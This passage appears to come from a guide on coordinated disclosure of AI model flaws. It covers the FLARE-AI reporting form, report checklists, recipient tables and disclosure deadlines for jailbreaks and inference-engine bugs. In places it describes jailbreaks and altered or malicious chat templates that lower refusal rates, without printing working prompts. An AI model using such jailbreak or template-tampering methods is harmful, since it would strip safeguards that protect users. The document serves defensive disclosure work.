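This suits flaws in engines and desktop tools, which are ordinary software, but it fits model behaviour less well. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model has no clear boundary between working properly and being exploited, and that everyone expects it to make some mistakes. A reliable method for getting any message past a spam filter is worth reporting, but a single spam message that gets through is not. The catalogue has also treated fairly similar cases differently. A flaw that let researchers copy Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE identifier. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the bypass but it received no CVE identifier.

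Even so, a coordinator's note would have been useful in the template case. Pillar's published timeline lists reports to only two companies, although the same files run in several engines and desktop tools. CERT/CC could have contacted the makers of all these programs at once, though it couldn't have made any of them act.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 others, focuses on flaws that transfer from one AI system to another. Its proposals, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, include legal protection for researchers. Finders would complete a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone in the supply chain who could help, including data providers, developers,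 hubs, hosts and application builders. It would also decide how long to wait before informing the public.

When a flaw transfers between systems, there is good reason to tell more people about it, but a leak also does more harm, as Longpre and Appel acknowledge. An attacker can use a jailbreak that works on six models against all of them, and one careless recipient is enough to reveal it. The centre also wouldn't always know whom to contact, because companies often build models into their products without saying so. This is even harder with open-weight models, since nobody has a list of the copies.

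A finder can also send warnings too widely on too little evidence. Longpre and Appel say that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, but a finder can't assume this of any particular flaw. Trying the same prompts on two or three other models takes little time and gives their developers some evidence of whether those models share the flaw.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this, an open-source website where a finder fills in one form and can send the result to many organisations. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC and several public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tested the prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. The paper describes five problems.

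- Finders don't know where to report. Many of the AI researchers consulted had not heard of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already run, and fewer still knew of the public coordinators.
- The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Google lists four kinds of attack through prompts but includes only three in its bounty programme.
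- The forms ask for very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while one run by MITRE has 53. Developers want to know the exact version of a model and how the finder reached it, but most forms ask only for its name.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing or coordination, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
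- Few forms explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess, chiefly sexual images of children. Attaching such an image as evidence could itself be a crime.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site stops the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Pillar's template finding, for example, had caused no known harm but could be used maliciously, so the form would treat it as a vulnerability.

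The report form has up to 30 fields, only six of them required, as a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted a detailed one. The required fields cover the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so a finder can remain anonymous, though recipients then can't ask questions. Other optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and any plans for publication.

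The site then produces a file that both people and software can read, and by default keeps no copy. The finder can download the report or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The site suggests some recipients based on the systems and kind of harm the finder selected. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports can go straight into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerabilities, where CERT/CC staff decide whether to contact other vendors.

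This removes a lot of repetitive work. It is not yet known whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also warn that a central collection of flaws could attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it.

The most important gap for open-weight models is the handling of flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, for instance when someone fine-tunes a flawed model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it for future development. The automatic routing starts from the model's name, so if a finder selects Phi-4-mini to report an altered copy, the obvious recipient is Microsoft, which can't change that copy. None of the six required fields is specifically for the file, template or engine the finder used.

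Among developers, the survey examined only the forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It left out Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released widely used open-weight models. The consultation also concentrated on organisations in North America and Europe. For now, a finder can use FLARE-AI to reach many recipients but has to provide the supply-chain details and some of the addresses.

### What to put in the report

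A report on an open-weight model needs enough detail for a stranger to recreate the same set-up. "Qwen3-32B at 4 bits", for example, is too vague because it could describe hundreds of files. The checklist below covers details that the standard forms tend to miss.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | Repository name and the exact commit or version | Publishers can replace a file without changing its name |
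| File hash | SHA-256 hash of each model file | This digital fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file |
| Template | Text and hash of the template actually used, with any differences from the official one | The template on the hub's page may not be the one in the file |
| Precision | Quantization method, number of bits and who made the conversion | Two 4-bit copies can behave differently |
| Engine version | Release or commit, launch options and hardware | A newer release may already contain the fix |
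| Host | Provider, service name, region, time and any request identifiers | A host can change its set-up without notice |
| Other settings | Decoding settings, standing instructions and filters | Any of these can change whether a model refuses |
| Evidence | Number of prompts, results in the failing and reference set-ups, and scoring method | A few selected replies prove little |
| Prior disclosure | Who else knows, when they learned of it, and whether anything is public | Recipients can coordinate, and can tell how urgent it is |
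| Request | The change the finder wants this recipient to make | Otherwise the recipient may assume that the problem belongs to someone else |

Not every item applies to every report. With a hosted model, the finder usually can't obtain a file hash or see the template, and it is better to write "unknown" than to guess. It is worth saying whether the flaw is already public, even if the form has no field for it. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a question about it.

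The report should open with the finding and the request. For the invented example above, in which a repackaged template made a model refuse fewer harmful prompts, a message to the redistributor might begin like this:

> The chat template in the GGUF file identified below differs from the developer's. With the original weights in llama.cpp, the model refused 470 of 500 harmful prompts using the developer's template and 410 using yours. Quantization made little difference. I don't know how the change came about. Please replace the template and add a note for people who have already downloaded the file. I have also told the developer, but I haven't made this public.

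This gives the redistributor something to check and doesn't accuse anyone. If the template contained hidden instructions, the finder should send the evidence to the hub instead and ask it to remove the file. Contacting the uploader could give an attacker time to publish the same file under another name.

Different recipients need different attachments. The developer may need the full set of prompts to reproduce a failure, while a hub can act on a file hash and the differences between two templates. An incident database that publishes its entries doesn't need any working prompts. A working jailbreak is more likely to leak the more people have it, so the finder should send it privately and only to those who need it to fix the flaw.

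### Where to send it

The table below lists suggested recipients for reports of each kind of flaw. The first is usually the party that can fix the cause, and the others can warn users or limit the damage in the meantime.

| Kind of flaw | Tell first | Then tell | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can crash or take over an engine | Engine maintainers, privately | Library maintainers if the code is theirs; CERT/CC if several engines are affected | A fix, an advisory and a CVE identifier |
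| Malicious file or template on a hub | The hub | The original developer and makers of desktop tools | Removal and a warning |
| Wrong or outdated template, apparently by mistake | Whoever supplied it: redistributor, engine or developer | The hub, if the supplier won't correct it | A corrected template |
| Quantized copy that refuses less often | The redistributor | Maintainers of the quantization tool, if other files show the same loss | A new conversion or a note on the page |
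| Unsafe default in a desktop tool | The tool's maker | Engine maintainers, if the default comes from them | A safer default |
| Hosted copy less safe than the original | The host | The developer | Details of the set-up, then a correction |
| Jailbreak of one open-weight model | The developer | Hosts that serve the model | Filters now and better training in the next version |
| Jailbreak that works on several developers' models | Each developer, directly or through FLARE-AI | CERT/CC and the main hosts | The same, with an agreed date for publication |
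| Flaw that has already caused harm | Whoever can stop it | The AI Incident Database; for cyberattacks, the national agency, such as CISA in the United States | Immediate action and a record |
| Child sexual abuse material | NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain | The developer, without any of the material | Guidance before doing anything else |

Finding the right address within a company can take some care. OpenAI, for instance, has one form for objectionable content and another for security vulnerabilities, and Longpre and colleagues note that its options can overlap. Bounty programmes often exclude jailbreaks, so the finder won't be paid for reporting one, but the company may still want the report through another channel.

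Deciding whom to tell is hardest for jailbreaks of open-weight models, because the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. The developer is still the right first contact, because it can test whether its other models have the same weakness, train the next version to resist it and publish guidance for people who run the current one. Many developers also sell access to their own models and can immediately add a filter to that service.

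A model can sometimes be partly repaired without retraining. Fogel and colleagues tested protective templates that marked the user's text as untrusted. Combined with standing instructions that emphasised safety, the templates raised the refusal rate for jailbreak prompts by an average of 12.5 per cent across seven models. The models still answered all the harmless questions, but these were simple factual ones, so the test doesn't show whether the models would also refuse legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

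A protective template helps a company that offers a chatbot to the public, since its users can't change the template. It doesn't stop someone who runs the model at home and wants harmful answers, because that person can remove it. A finder should therefore ask hosts and application builders to use one, but shouldn't describe the jailbreak as fixed.

A popular model such as DeepSeek's can have more than 20 hosts, and it is less clear how many of them to tell. Each host that is told can protect its own customers but might also leak the jailbreak. A sensible compromise is to start with the developer and the hosts that have a security contact and serve many users, then tell the others once there is a filter or template they can install.

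## Setting a publication deadline

The finder should also state in the report when they plan to publish. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists. This gives the vendor a reason to hurry, since its customers will learn of the flaw that day. But if the vendor misses the date, attackers will learn of the flaw too, and users will have no fix to install. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery, and exploit it before users know about it.

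How long to wait before publishing depends mainly on how much a deadline speeds up the fix and how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw. The best evidence on fix times comes from large software companies, and the published estimates of rediscovery predate AI systems that can find vulnerabilities in large numbers.

### What deadlines do to vendors

A vendor left to itself tends to fix flaws too slowly, because its users bear most of the cost of an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A public body such as CERT/CC chooses T, the time it will wait before publishing, and the vendor then chooses τ, the time it takes to release a patch. In simplified form, the vendor picks the τ that minimises

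C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

Here C is the cost of developing the patch, which rises as the vendor works faster, and L is what users lose to attacks. The vendor bears only a share of those losses, λ, for example through lost sales. The cost to society is C + L, so when λ is below 1 the vendor patches later than it should. Attacks increase after publication, so a shorter deadline T makes delay more expensive for the vendor. But if T is too short, users face those attacks without a patch.

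Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer wait doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the public body should publish sooner, although users who can't apply the workaround may end up worse off. With open-weight models, a host can apply a filter as a workaround, but many home users can't.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of this theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website with a public vulnerability database, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. For example, if a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day, half of its patches will be out after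 about 69 days, compared with about 27 days if the chance is 2.5 per cent. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

The study measures the effect of publication, not of a warning about upcoming publication. Flaws that became public early may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected how fast vendors fixed them.

Evidence on deadlines comes mostly from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to a policy page that has since been updated (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now gives vendors 90 days, plus up to 14 more if a fix is about to arrive. Of 1,927 flaws it reported under these rules between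 February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

Schoen (2022), a member of the team, gives more detail on 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors took 61 days on average to fix them, and the yearly average fell from 67 days to 52. The average was 25 days for the Linux kernel and 83 for Microsoft. Schoen attributes Microsoft's longer time partly to its monthly release schedule. There was no control group, so other changes in the industry may explain some of the improvement.

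Schoen also found that in open-source browsers, a fix appeared in the public code after 8.8 days on average, but users waited another 37.3 days for a release that contained it. If other software is similar, a deadline may mainly affect how quickly vendors release fixes rather than how quickly they write them.

Google Project Zero also keeps a public list of its 2026 reports. By 3 November, vendors had fixed 57 of the listed flaws, in 48 days on average. They fixed 19 within 30 days and 29 within 45. The true average will be higher because many reports, including some slow ones, are still open. Six reports had already passed their deadline without a fix, five of them for flaws in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

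### Volunteers and flaws that no patch fixes

Most of these results concern companies that sell products. Apple, Microsoft and Google account for 220 of the 346 fixed flaws in Schoen's comparison of vendors. A company can move paid staff onto an urgent problem, and it may lose customers if it doesn't. An unpaid maintainer may have no customers to lose and has to do the extra work in the evenings. In the model, λ is small and fixing flaws faster is harder, so a deadline may have much less effect.

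Even so, some open-source projects fix flaws very quickly. On Project Zero's 2026 list, the Linux kernel's five fixes took between 7 and 31 days, and FreeType, a library that draws fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Ollama had a proposed fix 23 days after Cyera's report. But companies pay many of the people who work on Linux, and Ollama is a company. Schoen also warns that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports unusually fast because they trust them and know the team will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. If every finder set a deadline, vendors couldn't put every report first.

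Jailbreaks are even harder to fit into this system. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one step of an attack and the rest takes skill and money. It says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little extra work. A jailbreak can need none, since anyone can copy a working prompt into a chat window.

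Retraining an open-weight model doesn't solve the problem either, because old copies will still be vulnerable however long the finder waits to publish the details. With ordinary software, the finder can publish them once users have had time to update.

### Current policies

The table compares the policies of four organisations that report flaws to others. All four policies are voluntary, and legal reporting duties have separate deadlines.

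| Policy | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | Full details after a fix | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | No fixed wait | Longer for changes to standards or core parts of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days, with public notice within about a week that a report exists | 7 days | After 30 days | 14 more days if a fix is due in that time |
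| OpenAI | None | May publish | No fixed wait | Normally waits for consent, but may publish if the vendor is unresponsive or slow |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | After 45 days | Extensions in some cases |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days, plus up to 7 more | After 30 days | 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress; longer for very difficult fixes |

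CERT/CC (2000) introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000 and has kept it since. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes 45 days as already tough for a large organisation, and argues that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. The policy sets a deadline because, without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

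Project Zero added its early notice in July 2025 as a trial. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that companies that build on a supplier's product often adopt its fixes long after the supplier has them. Ollama's users face this delay when they wait for a fix in llama.cpp. With an early notice, companies that use the supplier's product know to expect a fix.

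Willis argues that such a notice doesn't help attackers, since all complex software has flaws. This is convincing for software as large as Windows, but less so for a small library, where an attacker with a capable AI model could search all the code once the notice confirmed that it had a flaw. For a small inference engine, privately warning the main hosts and the makers of the main desktop tools is probably safer.

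OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. It doesn't commit to a timetable and usually makes publication depend on the vendor's consent. This spares maintainers from arbitrary deadlines, but a vendor can't tell when its delay will become unacceptable. OpenAI can publish without consent if it judges that the vendor is unlikely to act or hasn't been diligent enough.

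By contrast, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November 2026 a cut in the deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45. The company argues that the old deadline assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that independent rediscovery was unlikely, and that neither is true any longer. It will also take a report to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, instead of 30.

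The full rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* are more flexible than the headline figures. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view of a flaw's severity, which can determine whether the deadline is 30 or 45 days. When the same pattern affects many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before publication. It can also agree to a longer schedule if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

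Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Anthropic gave no separate deadline for those (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The policy also covers only software vulnerabilities, so it gives no guidance on jailbreaks.

### How soon someone else will find the flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and reached quite different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws. After 14 years the figure was 40 per cent, as CyberScoop reported. Such data would not include attackers who found a flaw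 and kept quiet, so the real rate could be higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws in products that many researchers examine. According to Naked Security, the first version of their paper covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) then reported two mistakes in the paper. The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android.

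Neither study provides much evidence about inference engines in 2026. Anthropic writes that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. Some of the data should exist, since the valid findings on the company's dashboard include real bugs that somebody had already reported. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, forecasts that other researchers using AI will find many of the flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

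The older figures can still be used to work out what a deadline might achieve. Suppose that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, and that a share p of flaws is found again within a year. The share found again within t days is then

1 − (1 − p)^(t/365)

With p at 15 per cent, from the lower end of the first Harvard estimate, about 4 per cent of flaws would be found again within 90 days. The last row of the table instead assumes that half of all flaws are found again within 90 days. No study supports this rate, which was chosen to show what a large effect of AI would look like.

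| Rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 15% a year | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Half within 90 days (assumed) | 21% | 29% | 50% |

A vendor that fixes flaws in 30 days instead of 90 avoids fewer than 3 rediscoveries per 100 flaws at the 15 per cent rate, and 29 at the assumed rate. The argument for much shorter deadlines therefore depends heavily on a rediscovery rate that nobody has published.

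The daily chance of rediscovery may not be constant, either. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original disclosure. That is at least 6 per cent of all Chrome flaws and 13 per cent of all Android flaws, far more than a constant rate would give. A 30-day deadline can only prevent later rediscoveries, which affected at most about 4 in 100 Chrome flaws. If rediscovery in inference engines follows the same pattern, a temporary protection in the first week could help more than an earlier publication date.

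### Is 30 days too short?

There are good arguments for shorter deadlines. Vendors respond to publication, and several open-source projects already fix flaws within a month. AI models can help write patches, and Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can. Some vendors may also be taking the whole 90 days because the deadline allows it. On Project Zero's 2026 list, 17 of the 57 fixes took between 70 and 95 days, although set release schedules could also explain this.

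However, the risk of rediscovery is a reason to fix flaws sooner and does not by itself justify publishing them unfixed. Suppose a flaw has no fix after 30 days. Even at the assumed high rate, the chance that someone else will find it in the next 60 days is only 37 per cent, and that person may well be another honest researcher. If the original finder publishes the flaw, every attacker can read about it that day. Publication helps users only if the threat of it has already made the vendor work faster, or if users can protect themselves once they know, for example by switching off the affected feature.

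If vendors on Project Zero's list had worked no faster under a 30-day deadline with a 14-day extension, 28 of the 57 flaws would have become public without a fix. Vendors would surely have sped up somewhat, but AI help with writing patches shortens only that part of the process, which took 9 of the 46 days in Schoen's browser data. Rushing can also make patches worse. Google Project Zero mentions several cases where a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

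Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as the company knew, patched 629, or about 12 per cent of those reported. Many of the reports may be recent and some may be mistaken, so this isn't the share that maintainers fix by a deadline. Still, it suggests that maintainers are short of time, which an earlier deadline wouldn't give them.

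Anthropic has also found its existing deadline hard to enforce. In November it was still withholding details of serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. That may have been kinder to users, but a deadline has little effect on a vendor who expects the finder not to enforce it.

The evidence supports having a fixed date much more strongly than it supports any particular number of days. For a vulnerability in an inference engine, 45 days is a reasonable default, with two more weeks if the maintainers are clearly making progress. Thirty days makes sense for a serious flaw if the project has paid staff and the finder supplies a tested patch. A finder who sends dozens of reports to a small project should agree on a pace with its maintainers first, as Anthropic says it does with large batches, because the maintainers may be unable to meet a separate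 deadline for each report.

The finder should shorten any of these periods if attackers are already using the flaw. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a theoretical model in which disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. AI is making that search easier, so good measurements of rediscovery could justify shorter deadlines in general.

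### A clock for flaws that need retraining

The ordinary 45-day deadline works for many safety failures. A redistributor can replace a wrong chat template or a bad quantized file without training anything, so 45 days is more than enough. Setting a deadline is harder for a jailbreak that works on the original weights.

If the flaw were kept secret until the developer had retrained the model, hosts that didn't know about the jailbreak could go without a filter for many months. At the assumed high rate of rediscovery, someone else would have found three-quarters of such flaws within 180 days. Publishing everything after 45 days would be worse, because attackers could use a working prompt immediately and the old copies would never get a fix.

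A better approach is to set separate dates for the warning and the technical details. Hosts and application builders can act on a warning that contains no working prompts, and most of them don't need to know how the jailbreak works once they have a filter. The proposed schedule below takes some of its time periods from the policies above.

| Time | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer receives enough evidence to reproduce the jailbreak, and the clock starts |
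| Day 15 | If the developer hasn't replied, the finder asks a coordinator for help |
| Day 30 | The developer gives the main hosts a tested filter or protective template, and says whether and when it will retrain |
| Day 45 | The finder publishes a warning that names the affected models and describes the harm, the failure rate and the available protections |
| 30 days after the retrained model comes out, or day 180 if that is earlier | The finder publishes the method in general terms, without working prompts |

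The countdown to publication starts when the developer can reproduce the problem, so a vague report doesn't reduce the time the developer has to fix it. The finder can treat a report with all the details in the earlier checklist as enough to start the countdown, so that the developer can't delay by asking endless questions. If people are already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the finder should tell the hosts at once and publish the warning within 7 days.

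The day 30 deadline is for a filter because the developer can deliver one in time. A filter can miss attacks, and one built in a hurry may also block legitimate requests, so the developer should report how often each happens. If no filter works, the day 45 warning should include that so application builders can switch models or avoid using this one for sensitive purposes.

Day 180 is a judgement, not a figure from any study. Google's Project Zero usually waits 90 days, but it published the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws 216 days after reporting them because they were exceptionally hard to repair. An open-ended wait, however, would let a developer suppress research by never retraining. If the developer decides on day 30 not to retrain, the finder has no repaired version to wait for and can publish the general method sooner, once hosts have had time to install the filter.

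Working jailbreak prompts should stay private for as long as many people still run the vulnerable version, which may be years. This makes it harder for other researchers to check the finding or test whether their own models share the weakness, but the finder can share the prompts privately with developers and trusted researchers. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for model developers to exchange information about risks and protections in a similar way. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because someone with the skill to fine-tune an open-weight model can often remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

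A finder who stays silent for months may worry that someone else will get the credit, or that the developer will later dispute the date of the report. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding. The hash doesn't reveal the finding, but once the text is published, anyone can check that it matches the hash. The finder of a jailbreak can publish a hash of the report on day 0, if the report is long and specific enough that nobody could guess its exact wording.

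## Working with overloaded or silent maintainers

A deadline can speed up a fix only if somebody reads the report. Many open-source maintainers have little time for security work, and people using AI tools now send reports faster than maintainers can check them. Some projects don't answer even though they have paid staff. A finder often can't tell whether a silent project's maintainers are overloaded, missed the report or decided to ignore it.

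### Who reads the reports

*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22 of them. All 80 ran projects listed in GitHub's database of security advisories, so they had already dealt with at least one vulnerability. Even so, 51 had no background in security, 49 had no funding for their project, and 32 never reviewed how they handle vulnerabilities. Half of the interviewees maintained their projects alone.

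The survey asked open questions, so the true figures may be higher than those reported, since people forget things when they answer from memory. When asked about difficulties, 35 respondents mentioned a lack of understanding, such as not knowing how to start on a patch, 25 mentioned lack of time, and 23 lack of resources. Fifty took reports by email or mailing list and 20 through GitHub's private form, while nine accepted them in public and two ignored them. Lack of awareness was a barrier to using GitHub's security features for 33 respondents, so a project's missing form doesn't mean that its maintainers are unwilling to hear about flaws.

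Interview studies have had similar findings. In an earlier study, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 27 maintainers, only five of whom knew of anyone with a security role in their project, according to Ayala and colleagues. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 maintainers who had reviewed such reports. Ayala and colleagues write that these maintainers struggled most with finders who cared mainly about money or CVE identifiers and with pressure to review reports, especially when the finder threatened to publish before a patch was ready.

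None of these studies focused on AI projects, and the large inference engines are better staffed than most of the projects those studies covered. Hugging Face employs llama.cpp's core maintainers, and vLLM has a named team that handles vulnerabilities. A redistributor who quantizes models as a hobby probably has more in common with the people Ayala and colleagues surveyed.

### More reports, and better ones

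*Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects, including machine-learning software and frameworks for AI agents, received between January 2024 and September 2026. AI played a known or suspected part in 0.7 per cent of reports in 2024 and 11.1 per cent in September 2026. In most of these cases, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. Bugs that an AI found first were rarer, but reports of them rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

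Maintainers replied within 30 days to fewer than one in five reports of AI-found bugs. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict. Maintainers confirmed AI-found bugs about 11 percentage points less often than other bugs reported to the same project in the same quarter. They left more of them undecided but didn't reject significantly more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a flaw an AI notices in the code seems less urgent than one that has already caused trouble for a user.

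The total number of reports stayed roughly level. However, the study misses much of the increase that maintainers complain about, because it covers public issue trackers and finders usually report security flaws in private. Researchers are using GitHub's private channel at record scale, according to Evans (2026) in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate AI-generated reports, according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026).

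The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations. It isn't an AI project, but its small team faces the same kind of reports as AI projects do. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, when fewer than 5 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities. By April the share had risen to about 16 per cent, according to Liu and colleagues. In October curl's maintainer described the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

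Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, because a real flaw needs a fix, a CVE identifier and an advisory, whereas they can close a false report once they have disproved it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has described the strain in *Scrutinize our assessments* and other blog posts. Stenberg writes that just assessing a report can take from hours to several days and usually involves several members of the security team.

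In July 2026 the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest, although customers with paid support contracts still got help. On 26 October it began asking finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg estimates that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

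Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share it. Public handling also lets outsiders check a fix before release. Until now, people with AI tools have searched for mistakes in curl's fixes as soon as the project announced them, when it was too late to correct the release. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

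### Sending maintainers fewer raw findings

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have tried doing more of the work before a report reaches the project. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out how to fix it. They spent about two days on each project.

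Two of the six projects deal with AI: AutoGPT, a framework for AI agents, and FastMCP, which helps developers connect models to outside tools. The others were Caddy, Express, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 to 60 minutes before work on a fix can start, and that the checked reports made this much more efficient. At the usual rate, 100 reports a month would take 50 to 100 hours to read and understand.

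It isn't fair to compare the pilot's 56 per cent with the 12 per cent of reported flaws that maintainers have patched according to Anthropic's dashboard. All six pilot projects came from a list that GitHub supports through a security fund, while Anthropic's figure covers hundreds of projects of all kinds. Microsoft also announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a product to promote. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached users in a release, a step that outside help had done less to speed up.

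OpenAI supports a larger programme called Patch the Planet. OpenAI says security engineers review findings before maintainers see them and work with projects on patches and tests. In the programme's first week, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits says that by August the programme had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Projects had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23 per cent), and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. Expert checking therefore doesn't guarantee quick fixes when there are this many reports.

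OpenAI has proposed a more elaborate process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. Zorz (2026) sets out its five stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

1. Maintainers, finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
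2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for instance, while a distributor adapts the fix for older versions.
3. Governments join in. For PHP, these included several US bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

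OpenAI would choose early recipients by how many people they can protect, how long they need to prepare and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say, which respects their authority but gives them another difficult job when they are busiest. The maintainers of a small engine project with a critical flaw might do better to approve a list suggested by a coordinator. Five stages would be far too many for an ordinary bug in one desktop tool.

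### Whether private reports still deserve special treatment

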